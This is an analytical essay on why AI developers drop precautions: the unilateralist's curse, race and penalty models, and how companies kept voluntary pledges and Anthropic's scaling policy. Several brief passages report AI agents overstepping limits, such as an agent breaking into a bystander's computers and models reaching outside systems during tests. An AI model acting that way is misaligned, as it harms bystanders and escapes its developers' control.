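In the model, N actors are all considering the same step. The step has a true value V, which counts its good and bad effects on everyone and is the same whoever takes it. Each actor's estimate of V equals V plus a random error, which is independent of the other actors' errors and equally likely to be positive or negative. An actor takes the step if its estimate is above zero, and if even one actor takes it, the result affects everyone.

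If V is negative, an actor goes wrong only when its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. One actor then goes wrong with probability 1 − F(−V). All N actors hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the probability that at least one takes the harmful step is:

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

If V = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. The probability that at least one actor goes ahead is 1 − 0.841^5, or about 58 percent, with five actors and 97 percent with twenty, even though no individual is more reckless. The average of five estimates is usually close to the truth, but the highest one determines whether anyone goes ahead. It is on average 1.16 above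 the truth, which is enough to make a step worth −1 look slightly worthwhile.

If the same five actors vote and go ahead only when at least three are in favour, they take the harmful step about 3 percent of the time. The table adds two more rules and shows how each rule works for a good step with a value of +1.

| Rule for five actors | Harmful step (V = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V = +1) does not happen |
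|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One named actor decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

The actors, their errors and the usefulness of the step are the same in every row. If a precaution collapsed when any one developer could drop it, that would be a poor guide to whether it would survive a majority vote.

The gap widens if the decision comes up repeatedly. Suppose the five actors reconsider a worthwhile precaution every year and make fresh errors each time. The precaution would have about a 1 percent chance of surviving five years if any one of them could drop it, and about an 85 percent chance under majority rule. Real errors persist from year to year, so these figures exaggerate the difference, but a precaution that any one of five actors can drop is clearly fragile.

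### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. When any member of a group can act alone, a member acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to follow this principle: talking to the other actors, adjusting one's own threshold for acting, and deferring to a group or an authority.

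The obvious first step is for actors to share what they know, which may resolve their disagreement. But people often still disagree after a thorough discussion, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous. AI developers also have a legal problem. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause of the kind Anthropic has raised. According to another article, on the legal site Lawfare, OpenAI and Anthropic used only models already on the market when they tested each other's models in 2025, possibly because sharing unreleased ones would have attracted regulators' attention.

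An actor can also raise its own threshold without talking to anyone. Careful bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think the prize is worth, because they know the winner is often the person who most overestimated it. In one version of the model, where steps are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two actors should go ahead only if its estimate of the step's value is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. If all four do this, the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 falls from about 50 percent to 9 percent, but the chance that they miss a step worth +1 rises from almost zero to about 6 percent.

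Rational, altruistic actors would make some such adjustment unprompted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* works this out for scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery. A scientist who favours publication should notice that her choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others presumably think publishing is a bad idea, and she is probably the one who is mistaken. But if the others reason in the same way, they will keep quiet whatever they think, and she can learn nothing from their silence. The solution is for each scientist who favours publication to publish only some of the time. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved that when identical actors cannot communicate, the best strategy they can share is stable, meaning that no single actor can improve the result by switching to another.

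Stable strategies can still give poor results. If 15 scientists each have impressions that are right three-quarters of the time, and all of them act on those impressions, at least one publishes a harmful paper 99 percent of the time. If they randomise in the best way, this still happens about 43 percent of the time. A majority vote would make the wrong decision less than 2 percent of the time.

Real people adjust too little for what winning or losing would reveal. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses a set of auction experiments from 1994. Because of this mistake, participants bid 3.78 on average when fully rational buyers would have bid about 3.00, and 0.74 in a different design where the rational bid was about 1.00. Companies bidding in American federal auctions have done much better, but they have had practice, whereas a developer deciding whether to release an unusually dangerous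 model may get only one try.

### Law as something to defer to

An actor that defers can keep its own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person or to the whole group would work, even one that lets the tallest person decide. More practically, they suggest deferring to existing laws and customs or, where there are none, to a majority vote. An actor that cannot hold a vote can try to predict the result and abide by it.

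Some groups have restrained themselves without legal force. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar drew up guidelines in February 1975. So a voluntary norm can overcome the unilateralist's curse, at least for several months and in a profession whose members broadly trust one another.

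A norm of restraint works only if nearly everyone follows it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each alter the world's climate. Four promise to accept a majority vote, while the fifth wants to take part but will go ahead regardless of the result if it likes the idea. In the worked example, one such holdout raises the chance of the harmful step from 3 percent to 17 percent. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes the AI equivalent in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He points out that a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary will hurry whatever its rivals do, and would not want an agreement under which everyone slowed down.

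A binding rule moves the decision from the most optimistic developer to a legislature or regulator, and gives a developer that still disagrees a reason to comply. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) compare their principle to Joseph Raz's account of legal authority. Raz holds that an authority is normally legitimate if people are better at doing what they already have reason to do when they follow its directives than when they rely on their own judgement. A developer that sincerely wants to avoid disaster could therefore welcome a law that overrules its judgement.

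The model assumes that everyone complies, so its results don't guarantee that a legislature will pass such a law or that a regulator will enforce it. A national law also leaves other countries free to decide for themselves, which recreates the curse between governments.

### How well does the model fit AI developers?

The loss of boxing is an example of the curse only if connecting AI to the internet was a mistake. If a step is good, letting the most optimistic actor decide does no harm, and hundreds of millions of people have found connected chatbots useful. The incidents of July 2026 show that connected agents can do damage, but they don't show whether connecting AI has done more harm than good overall.

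The model also only partly fits the order of events. OpenAI's low estimate of the risk from WebGPT could have been an honest judgement at the optimistic end of the range. But in the model, one actor is enough to end the restraint and the others have no reason to follow, whereas Anthropic and the other developers did follow. Each new connection added some risk, and developers could have undone the connections. Competition for customers explains the imitation better than errors of judgement do.

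The curse fits the publication of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) much more closely. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes developers with similar models who disagree about precautions. If just one releases its model without restrictions, malicious users can use that model, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

Profit causes a different kind of failure. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a private laboratory as maximising its profit minus the share of the harm it takes into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step brings a developer a profit of 2 and does harm worth 3, of which the developer counts only a third. The step is worth −1 to the world and +1 to the developer. A developer that estimates everything perfectly will still take it, so neither discussion nor more modesty about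 its own judgement will help. According to a note in the 2013 version of the curse paper, a self-interested actor may do harm because its interests differ from everyone else's or because it overestimates its gain, and only the overestimate resembles the curse.

Barnett, of Mechanize, argued in a May 2025 comment on the essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* that each AI company already has a strong reason to avoid an AI catastrophe, because it would kill the company's engineers and investors along with everyone else. He concluded that the laboratories appear to race because they disagree about the facts, not for "game-theoretic" reasons. If so, the curse would be more relevant to AI, because it is a theory about disagreement. Barnett's test was whether companies were lobbying for everyone to slow down, as they would if they wanted it, and he knew of none that were.

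The result of that test now looks different. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, asked the American government to help build tools for slowing development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) described executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments or other outsiders to impose restraint. Asking for tools is milder than lobbying for a speed limit, though Amodei's November proposals come close to such lobbying. Barnett's argument also works best for extinction, because most of the harm from a badly supervised agent, such as a break-in at another company, falls on someone other than its developer.

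Commercial interest affects the remedy too. The model assumes that the errors cancel out, but people whose income depends on a product tend to think well of it. If all five actors in the example overestimate the step by 1, each has an even chance of approving it, so a majority vote among them would be no better than a coin toss. Bostrom and colleagues also note that people who thought an initiative was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out, so a vote limited to those who can act will leave them out. In AI, this would exclude most of the people who refused to build it. A legislature can include them, which gives law an advantage over an industry agreement even apart from penalties.

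### The case for mavericks

Armstrong, who had worked on the mathematics, accepted the argument but doubted that it mattered everywhere. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) gives the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because many later stages of testing are designed to catch dangerous drugs. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs who try things that most people think will fail. Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and he thought future AI belonged to all three. He also warned that if a large technology company gives a harmful but very popular product to many people at once, regulators are unlikely to succeed in removing it, which favours the usefulness argument.

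Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. Most of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought it wrong, so Daniel Ellsberg might not have leaked them had he followed the principle. In the 2013 version, they add that Galileo might have had to obey the Church, an implication they call "embarrassing".

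The paper replies that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did damage. It also suggests that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful counterweight, in which case removing it while the deference remained could have made things worse. These replies are reasonable, but the principle then depends on judging whether a particular field is too bold or too timid. AI shows little sign of excessive timidity, since several well-funded companies are hurrying to release more capable models.

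Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things already hold most people back, so a general principle of conformity would only slow progress. His examples of good unilateral action include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. He says that anyone who wants inaction should argue from specific harms.

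Tubman and Schindler are poor counterexamples to the model because they did not share an aim with the institutions they defied. A reader of Hornbein's essay makes the same objection about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers. Hornbein's demand for specific harms is more persuasive, and it suits a law better than a general habit of deference. A legislature can restrict one dangerous activity, such as giving an untested agent access to the internet, and leave everyone free to act on their own judgment in everything else.

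### When one refusal is enough

The curse also works in reverse when every member of a group must agree before it acts, because the most pessimistic member then decides. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In the worked example, five actors who must all agree will block a good step 58 percent of the time, as often as five actors who can each act alone will take an equally harmful step.

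The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared these arrangements decades earlier in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, which considers projects reviewed by two fallible people. Requiring both reviewers to approve a project, rather than either one, blocks more bad projects but also more good ones. Both approvals should be required if the projects on which the reviewers disagree do more harm than good on average; otherwise, one should be enough. Requiring both makes more sense when bad projects are common or when their losses are large compared with the gains from good ones. By that reasoning, releasing a new photo editor needs only one approval, while releasing an AI that could cause an irreversible disaster might need several, even if most such systems would turn out to be harmless.

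A mistaken restriction can also do serious harm. Commey points out that withholding a powerful model delays only people who cannot get a similar one elsewhere. In his baseline case, which rests on assumed figures, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43, so the restriction delays defenders longer. Hugging Face had a mild form of this problem when it investigated the July attack. Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything, since open release also helps casual criminals and nobody can undo it. Each of the four policies he compares is best under some assumptions.

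Carlsmith considers the harm of delaying AI that would have been safe. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of humanity, and a safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. He still thinks a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile if each year reduced the risk of catastrophe by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point. But if the risk were already tiny, or if the extra time did not reduce it, the delay would be a mistake. A law would impose that mistake on every company at once, and no developer who disagreed could legally prove the law wrong.

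Without an enforcer, an agreement can suffer from the curse both before and after it is signed. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical study of binding agreements, observes that an agreement needs everyone's signature to begin, while most treaties and commercial contracts let any one party withdraw. The party most reluctant to sign can therefore block a good agreement, and the party most eager to leave can later abandon it. A company cannot withdraw from a statute. In the United States, a federal bill normally needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president, and any of the three can block a restriction that would have done good. Repeal needs the same three approvals, so a federal restriction on AI would be hard to pass and hard to remove.

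## How do penalties change a race between developers?

Even a developer that judges the danger of its product perfectly may drop a precaution, because a rival that drops it first will take some of its customers. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, treats this as a game between the two companies. A law adds a second game, between each company and a regulator that might catch violations. Developers abandoned boxing when there was no such law, so they were playing only the first game.

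### Two developers and a fine

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a risky product that they can either restrain, for example by keeping it offline, or deploy in full. The invented numbers below show how well each developer does by its own standards, with A's result first.

| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A deploys | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by restraining. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by restraining. Deploying is therefore better for A whatever B does, which makes it A's *dominant* choice. The same is true for B. Both deploy and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

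If a law punishes deployment, A's result falls by the expected penalty whenever A deploys. The expected penalty is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

| A's choice | If B restrains | If B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Deploy, no law | 4 | 2 |
| Deploy, expected penalty of 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Deploy, expected penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

With an expected penalty of 1.5, restraint is the dominant strategy. Both developers restrain and get 3 without paying a fine, so the law leaves them better off. With an expected penalty of 0.5, deploying is still dominant. Both deploy and get 1.5, so the law makes them poorer without changing what they do. The threshold is 1, the amount a developer gains by deploying whatever its rival does. The product is equally useful in both cases, but developers have to follow a rival that deploys only when the penalty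 is below that threshold.

A fine can change a company's decision to race when fear of a disaster does not. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes a model by Tan in which the expected loss from a misaligned AI is the same for the company that moves first and the one that follows. The loss therefore cancels out when a company compares leading with following, and the companies may race even when the risk makes the project's expected value negative. A fine does not cancel out, because it falls only on the company that breaks the rule.

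### How large must the penalty be?

The standard test comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), whose *Crime and punishment* analysed lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. Becker did not take obedience for granted. In the summary on FindLaw, a legal reference site, a person commits an offence if its expected value to them is positive, and a higher chance of punishment or a harsher one can make that value negative. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a law deters if:

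probability of punishment × size of punishment > gain from the offence

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by launching a model early without the tests that the law requires. A maximum fine of $1 million cannot deter the developer, even if the regulator catches every offender, because it would pay the fine and keep $49 million. If the company takes in $30 billion a year, a fine of 3 percent of turnover comes to $900 million, which deters if the chance of punishment exceeds 50/900, or about 5.6 percent.

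Regulators do not always impose the maximum penalty. If the company expected to pay only a tenth of it, or $90 million, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 56 percent.

Fines are also not the only sanction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the condition that adds a further loss to the penalty. A company complies if doing so costs less than the probability of detection times the sum of the two. That loss could come from being forced to withdraw a product. If withdrawal would cost the developer $500 million in sales, even the law with the $1 million fine would deter it once the chance of punishment exceeded about 10 percent. The European Union's AI Office can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can seek fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, *How Much Power Does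 the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026).

A sanction can also cancel out the time an offender saved. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models a race in which developers can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, and concludes that such punishment generally reduces unsafe behaviour.

The usefulness argument matters here because more useful AI makes an early launch more profitable. If an early launch were worth $2 billion instead of $50 million, a $900 million fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain. A fine tied to turnover grows with a company's sales, so a young company with small sales would face a small fine even if it had a chance at an enormous market. People who expect AI to become vastly more valuable therefore have good reason to doubt that today's fines will be large enough, but less reason to doubt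 sanctions that remove the gain, such as withdrawing the product from the market.

### When a rule only has to reassure

In the first table, each developer would like to deploy while its rival holds back. But a company that seriously fears a disaster may not want that. Suppose deploying alone is worth only 2.5:

| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A deploys | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

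A's best choice is now to do whatever B does. Mutual restraint and mutual deployment are both stable, because neither company can gain by changing its choice alone. This is an *assurance game*, or stag hunt, and the obstacle to restraint is doubt about whether the other company will restrain. A should restrain only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

An expected penalty of 0.5 changed nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it lowers the confidence A needs in B's restraint from two-thirds to one-third. B faces the same penalty, which also gives A a reason to be more confident. A law can therefore work partly by giving each company reason to believe the other will hold back, even if the fine alone would be too small to stop a company determined to deploy.

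At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added it was very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both remarks and models two companies whose progress risks a disaster that would end all their profits. Each company continues whatever the other does when the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, but when the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops.

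In that second case, the companies stop if each can see at once that the other has stopped and both know that they are rational. They may race until disaster if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks it too likely that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. Faster news does not always help, because a company may then wait for its rival to stop first.

Remarks at Davos don't commit companies to anything, so they are weak evidence about which game the companies are playing. Experiments offer slightly stronger evidence. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game by Domingos and Han in which a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but each unsafe move raises the chance that the company will lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in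 a similar race responded to their opponent's last move and chose the unsafe move more often when they were behind. Many players seem to make their own caution depend on their rival's, as in an assurance game. However, they were not running companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so real developers may behave differently.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat both games as cases of one rule. A company should cooperate if the expected value of doing so, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate, exceeds the expected value of defecting. Five things make this more likely:

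- more trust that the rival will cooperate
- a larger benefit when both cooperate
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a smaller gain for a company that defects alone
- a worse result when both defect

Fines and liability mainly affect the last two. The three authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, also ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they too profit from reaching the market early. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They note that the American nuclear industry's self-regulation is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real sanctions.

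### Models of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known formal model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability equal to its *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

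Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so:

probability of disaster = 1 − *μ*/(*en*)

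If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, the teams take full precautions and there is no disaster. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the probability to zero for two teams and 60 percent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging teams. Their model has no regulator, but it strongly supports having one. In the model, all the teams cut safety by the same amount, so each of the *n* teams still wins 1/*n* of the time, as it would if they all took full precautions. A law that held every team to full safety would therefore prevent the disasters without reducing any team's chance of winning.

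Information about skill makes this race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values of 1, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows both teams' skill, because a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain. Their two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. The results differ because companies in the later model can respond to each other. A company that can see its rival speeding up can threaten to do the same, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions only once. The later model is closer to how AI companies behave, which favours rules that make companies reveal what they have built.

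That model also suggests when companies might slow down without a law. If companies respond only to the current state of the race, racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low compared with the profits. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, and at high levels only restraint is. But the companies count a disaster only as lost profit, so they may race at a level of danger the public would find intolerable.

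*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares restraint by one developer with a rule that binds every developer. In its model, three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, as AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each gets the full benefit of finishing early but counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. Gan assumes that they spend half their computing power this way, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

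| Who slows down | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% |
| One developer, almost to a halt | 57% |
| All three, by at most 12 months | 47% |
| All three, almost to a halt | 6% |

When one developer almost stops, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and risk falls by only 27 percent as much as it would under a common rule. The starting risk of 75 percent comes from a scenario, not from data. If the starting risk is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. The comparison between restricting one company and restricting all of them is more informative than any of these percentages, and it fits the history of boxing, where one company keeping its chatbot offline did not stop its rivals from connecting theirs.

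### Rules that miss or do harm

Legal force is not enough if the law regulates the wrong thing. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of safety controls and audits with no penalties. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, even if it becomes law, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. Safety rules can still lower the risk. But when every developer in the model must use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, developers also raise the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent.

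A weak standard can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it. Without regulation, the specialist adds to whatever safety the first company provides. If the law sets a low minimum, the first company may do less and leave the specialist to bring the product just up to that minimum. This cannot happen if the minimum is at least as high as the safety level the market would have reached without regulation.

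Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, examine when regulating a race helps at all. They simulate developers who copy whichever strategies pay best. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and work faster, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. If the race is short and skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, the results depend on the probability of a setback:

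- Below 33 percent, developers choose to be unsafe and do better on average that way, so enforcing safety lowers welfare.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but they drift into being unsafe. Regulation helps here.
- Above 78 percent, they choose safety without being told to.

Regulation helps in a wider range of cases when there are more developers, because an unsafe developer is more likely to win. But in a long race, developers earn more from each product along the way than from the final prize, and they can be too cautious, in which case less monitoring may raise welfare.

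Han and colleagues are right that a regulator needs to know how dangerous a technology is before deciding to slow it. But their model defines welfare as the developers' average return. They also test a version in which a setback hurts several companies, but all of them are in the race. Welfare therefore excludes harm to bystanders, such as the harm done when an OpenAI agent broke into a bystander's computers in July 2026. If it included such harm, regulation would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

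### What the models leave out

Most of these models include either a race or an inspector, but a real law has to deal with both. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a research review, finds few attempts to quantify the effects of AI regulation and notes that existing models mostly assume an arms race or a winner-take-all contest.

The chance of punishment is the hardest number to estimate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80 percent of the time. The auditor has a 32 percent chance of finding any given fault in one audit, and a 69 percent chance over three audits. Both are far above the 5.6 percent needed to deter the early launch. But if only one in ten of the faults found in a single audit led to the full fine, the chance of punishment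 would be 3.2 percent, and the $900 million fine would not deter the launch. AI companies can also be slow to notice their own violations, as Anthropic was when its models reached outside systems during tests.

Monitoring may also become harder with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development while their stocks of computing power keep growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up, so the other needs closer monitoring to deter it. In one example, the agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth starting. A national law would face a similar problem if the computing power needed for a forbidden system became easy to hide.

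Inspectors respond to incentives as well. Suppose inspection is expensive and worthwhile only when violations are common. If the legislature doubles the fine from $900 million to $1.8 billion, the regulator can inspect less until the chance of punishment falls from 5.6 to 2.8 percent and the developer is again indifferent between obeying and cheating. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and notes that higher punishments reduced inspection in laboratory experiments, although offenders responded more than the theory predicts. So a larger fine probably helps, but less than one would expect from simple arithmetic.

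*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models an inspector who may work as hard as possible and still audit too rarely to deter a company. In the game in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), enforcement costs the regulator money, and it may choose not to enforce at all. Both possibilities are realistic for AI. In May 2026 Christoph described the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small, and the pool of independent experts able to evaluate them as even smaller.

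Finally, the tables treat the penalty as fixed, but legislators set it and companies lobby them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer prefers a law that binds both companies, worth 3, to no law, worth 2, but it would prefer an exemption for itself even more, because deploying alone is worth 4. A developer might therefore publicly support regulation while lobbying for loopholes. The tables also leave out customers. If both developers restrain themselves, customers who wanted the unrestricted product go without it, and in a democracy they can vote for legislators who promise to repeal the law.

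## What happened to joint promises without legal force?

Joint public promises by companies fall between voluntary isolation, which no developer promised, and law, which binds developers whether or not they agree to it. A company that breaks such a promise pays no fine but can expect criticism. In theory, each company also has less reason to fear losing customers by being cautious, because its rivals have signed the same text. AI developers made such promises at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

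### What the companies signed

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made in July 2023. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangers, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and pictures, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

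None of these commitments required a company to withhold a product or slow down. For example, the companies agreed to test what happens when a model uses outside tools, but not to keep any model from using them. They intended the commitments to last only until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in Seoul on 21 May 2024, went further. The companies promised to define the severe risks that their models might pose and, as Tech Monitor reported, to hold back products if they could not mitigate those risks. This was a restriction, at least on paper, but each company set its own thresholds and so could change them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations had joined by February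 2025.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had written a report on AI safety for the summit, welcomed the pledge but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their systems before release. But by late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

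### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough check on the first set of promises came two years later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. Two of the researchers separately made all 480 judgements, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described.

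The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which had signed last, scored 13 percent.

These figures measure what companies disclosed, so real compliance could be higher or lower. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. But Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there. The study also doesn't compare what companies did with what they would have done without signing, so a high score doesn't show that the promise changed their behaviour.

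The results for individual promises are more useful than the averages, because some promises were much more expensive to keep than others.

| Promise | Public evidence that companies kept it |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 companies |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | Average of 84% among the eight companies that make such models |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34%; eight of 16 companies scored zero |
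| Protect model weights | Average of 17%; 11 of 16 companies scored zero |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 companies |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 companies |

Every company reported what its models can do, which is also a form of advertising. Labelling did well partly because the industry already had a shared standard, and six of the eight companies concerned helped to steer the body behind it. Protecting weights from determined thieves is expensive, and the evidence for it was poor. Secrecy explains some of that, and so does the fact that several of the companies hardly develop models at all. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9 percent, but only 17 fits their figures for individual companies.)

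But cost does not explain the whole table. A company can run a reward scheme for bug reports or a public education programme cheaply, yet many signatories showed no sign of either. Some promises were so vague that it was hard to say what would count as keeping them, and the White House set up no way to monitor any of them, so even inexpensive promises could lapse.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

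The Seoul commitments relied on *safety frameworks*, the documents in which developers explain how they will assess and limit severe risks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Another 11 companies had frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a company follows its framework than whether it has one. Williams and Freund complain that even Anthropic, which now explains its decisions in its reports more systematically than any rival, largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

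In its original framework, Anthropic made one of the most demanding public promises of any developer. It would not build or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and it would pause if a model's abilities outgrew those safeguards. A footnote allowed an exception, at first only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could also relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent precautions.

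Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic had previously said it would protect model weights from theft by hostile states, but the new version made this a recommendation for the whole industry. The company kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and promised to make a serious effort to match any rival's better safeguards if the costs were comparable. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals that it said were not hard commitments.

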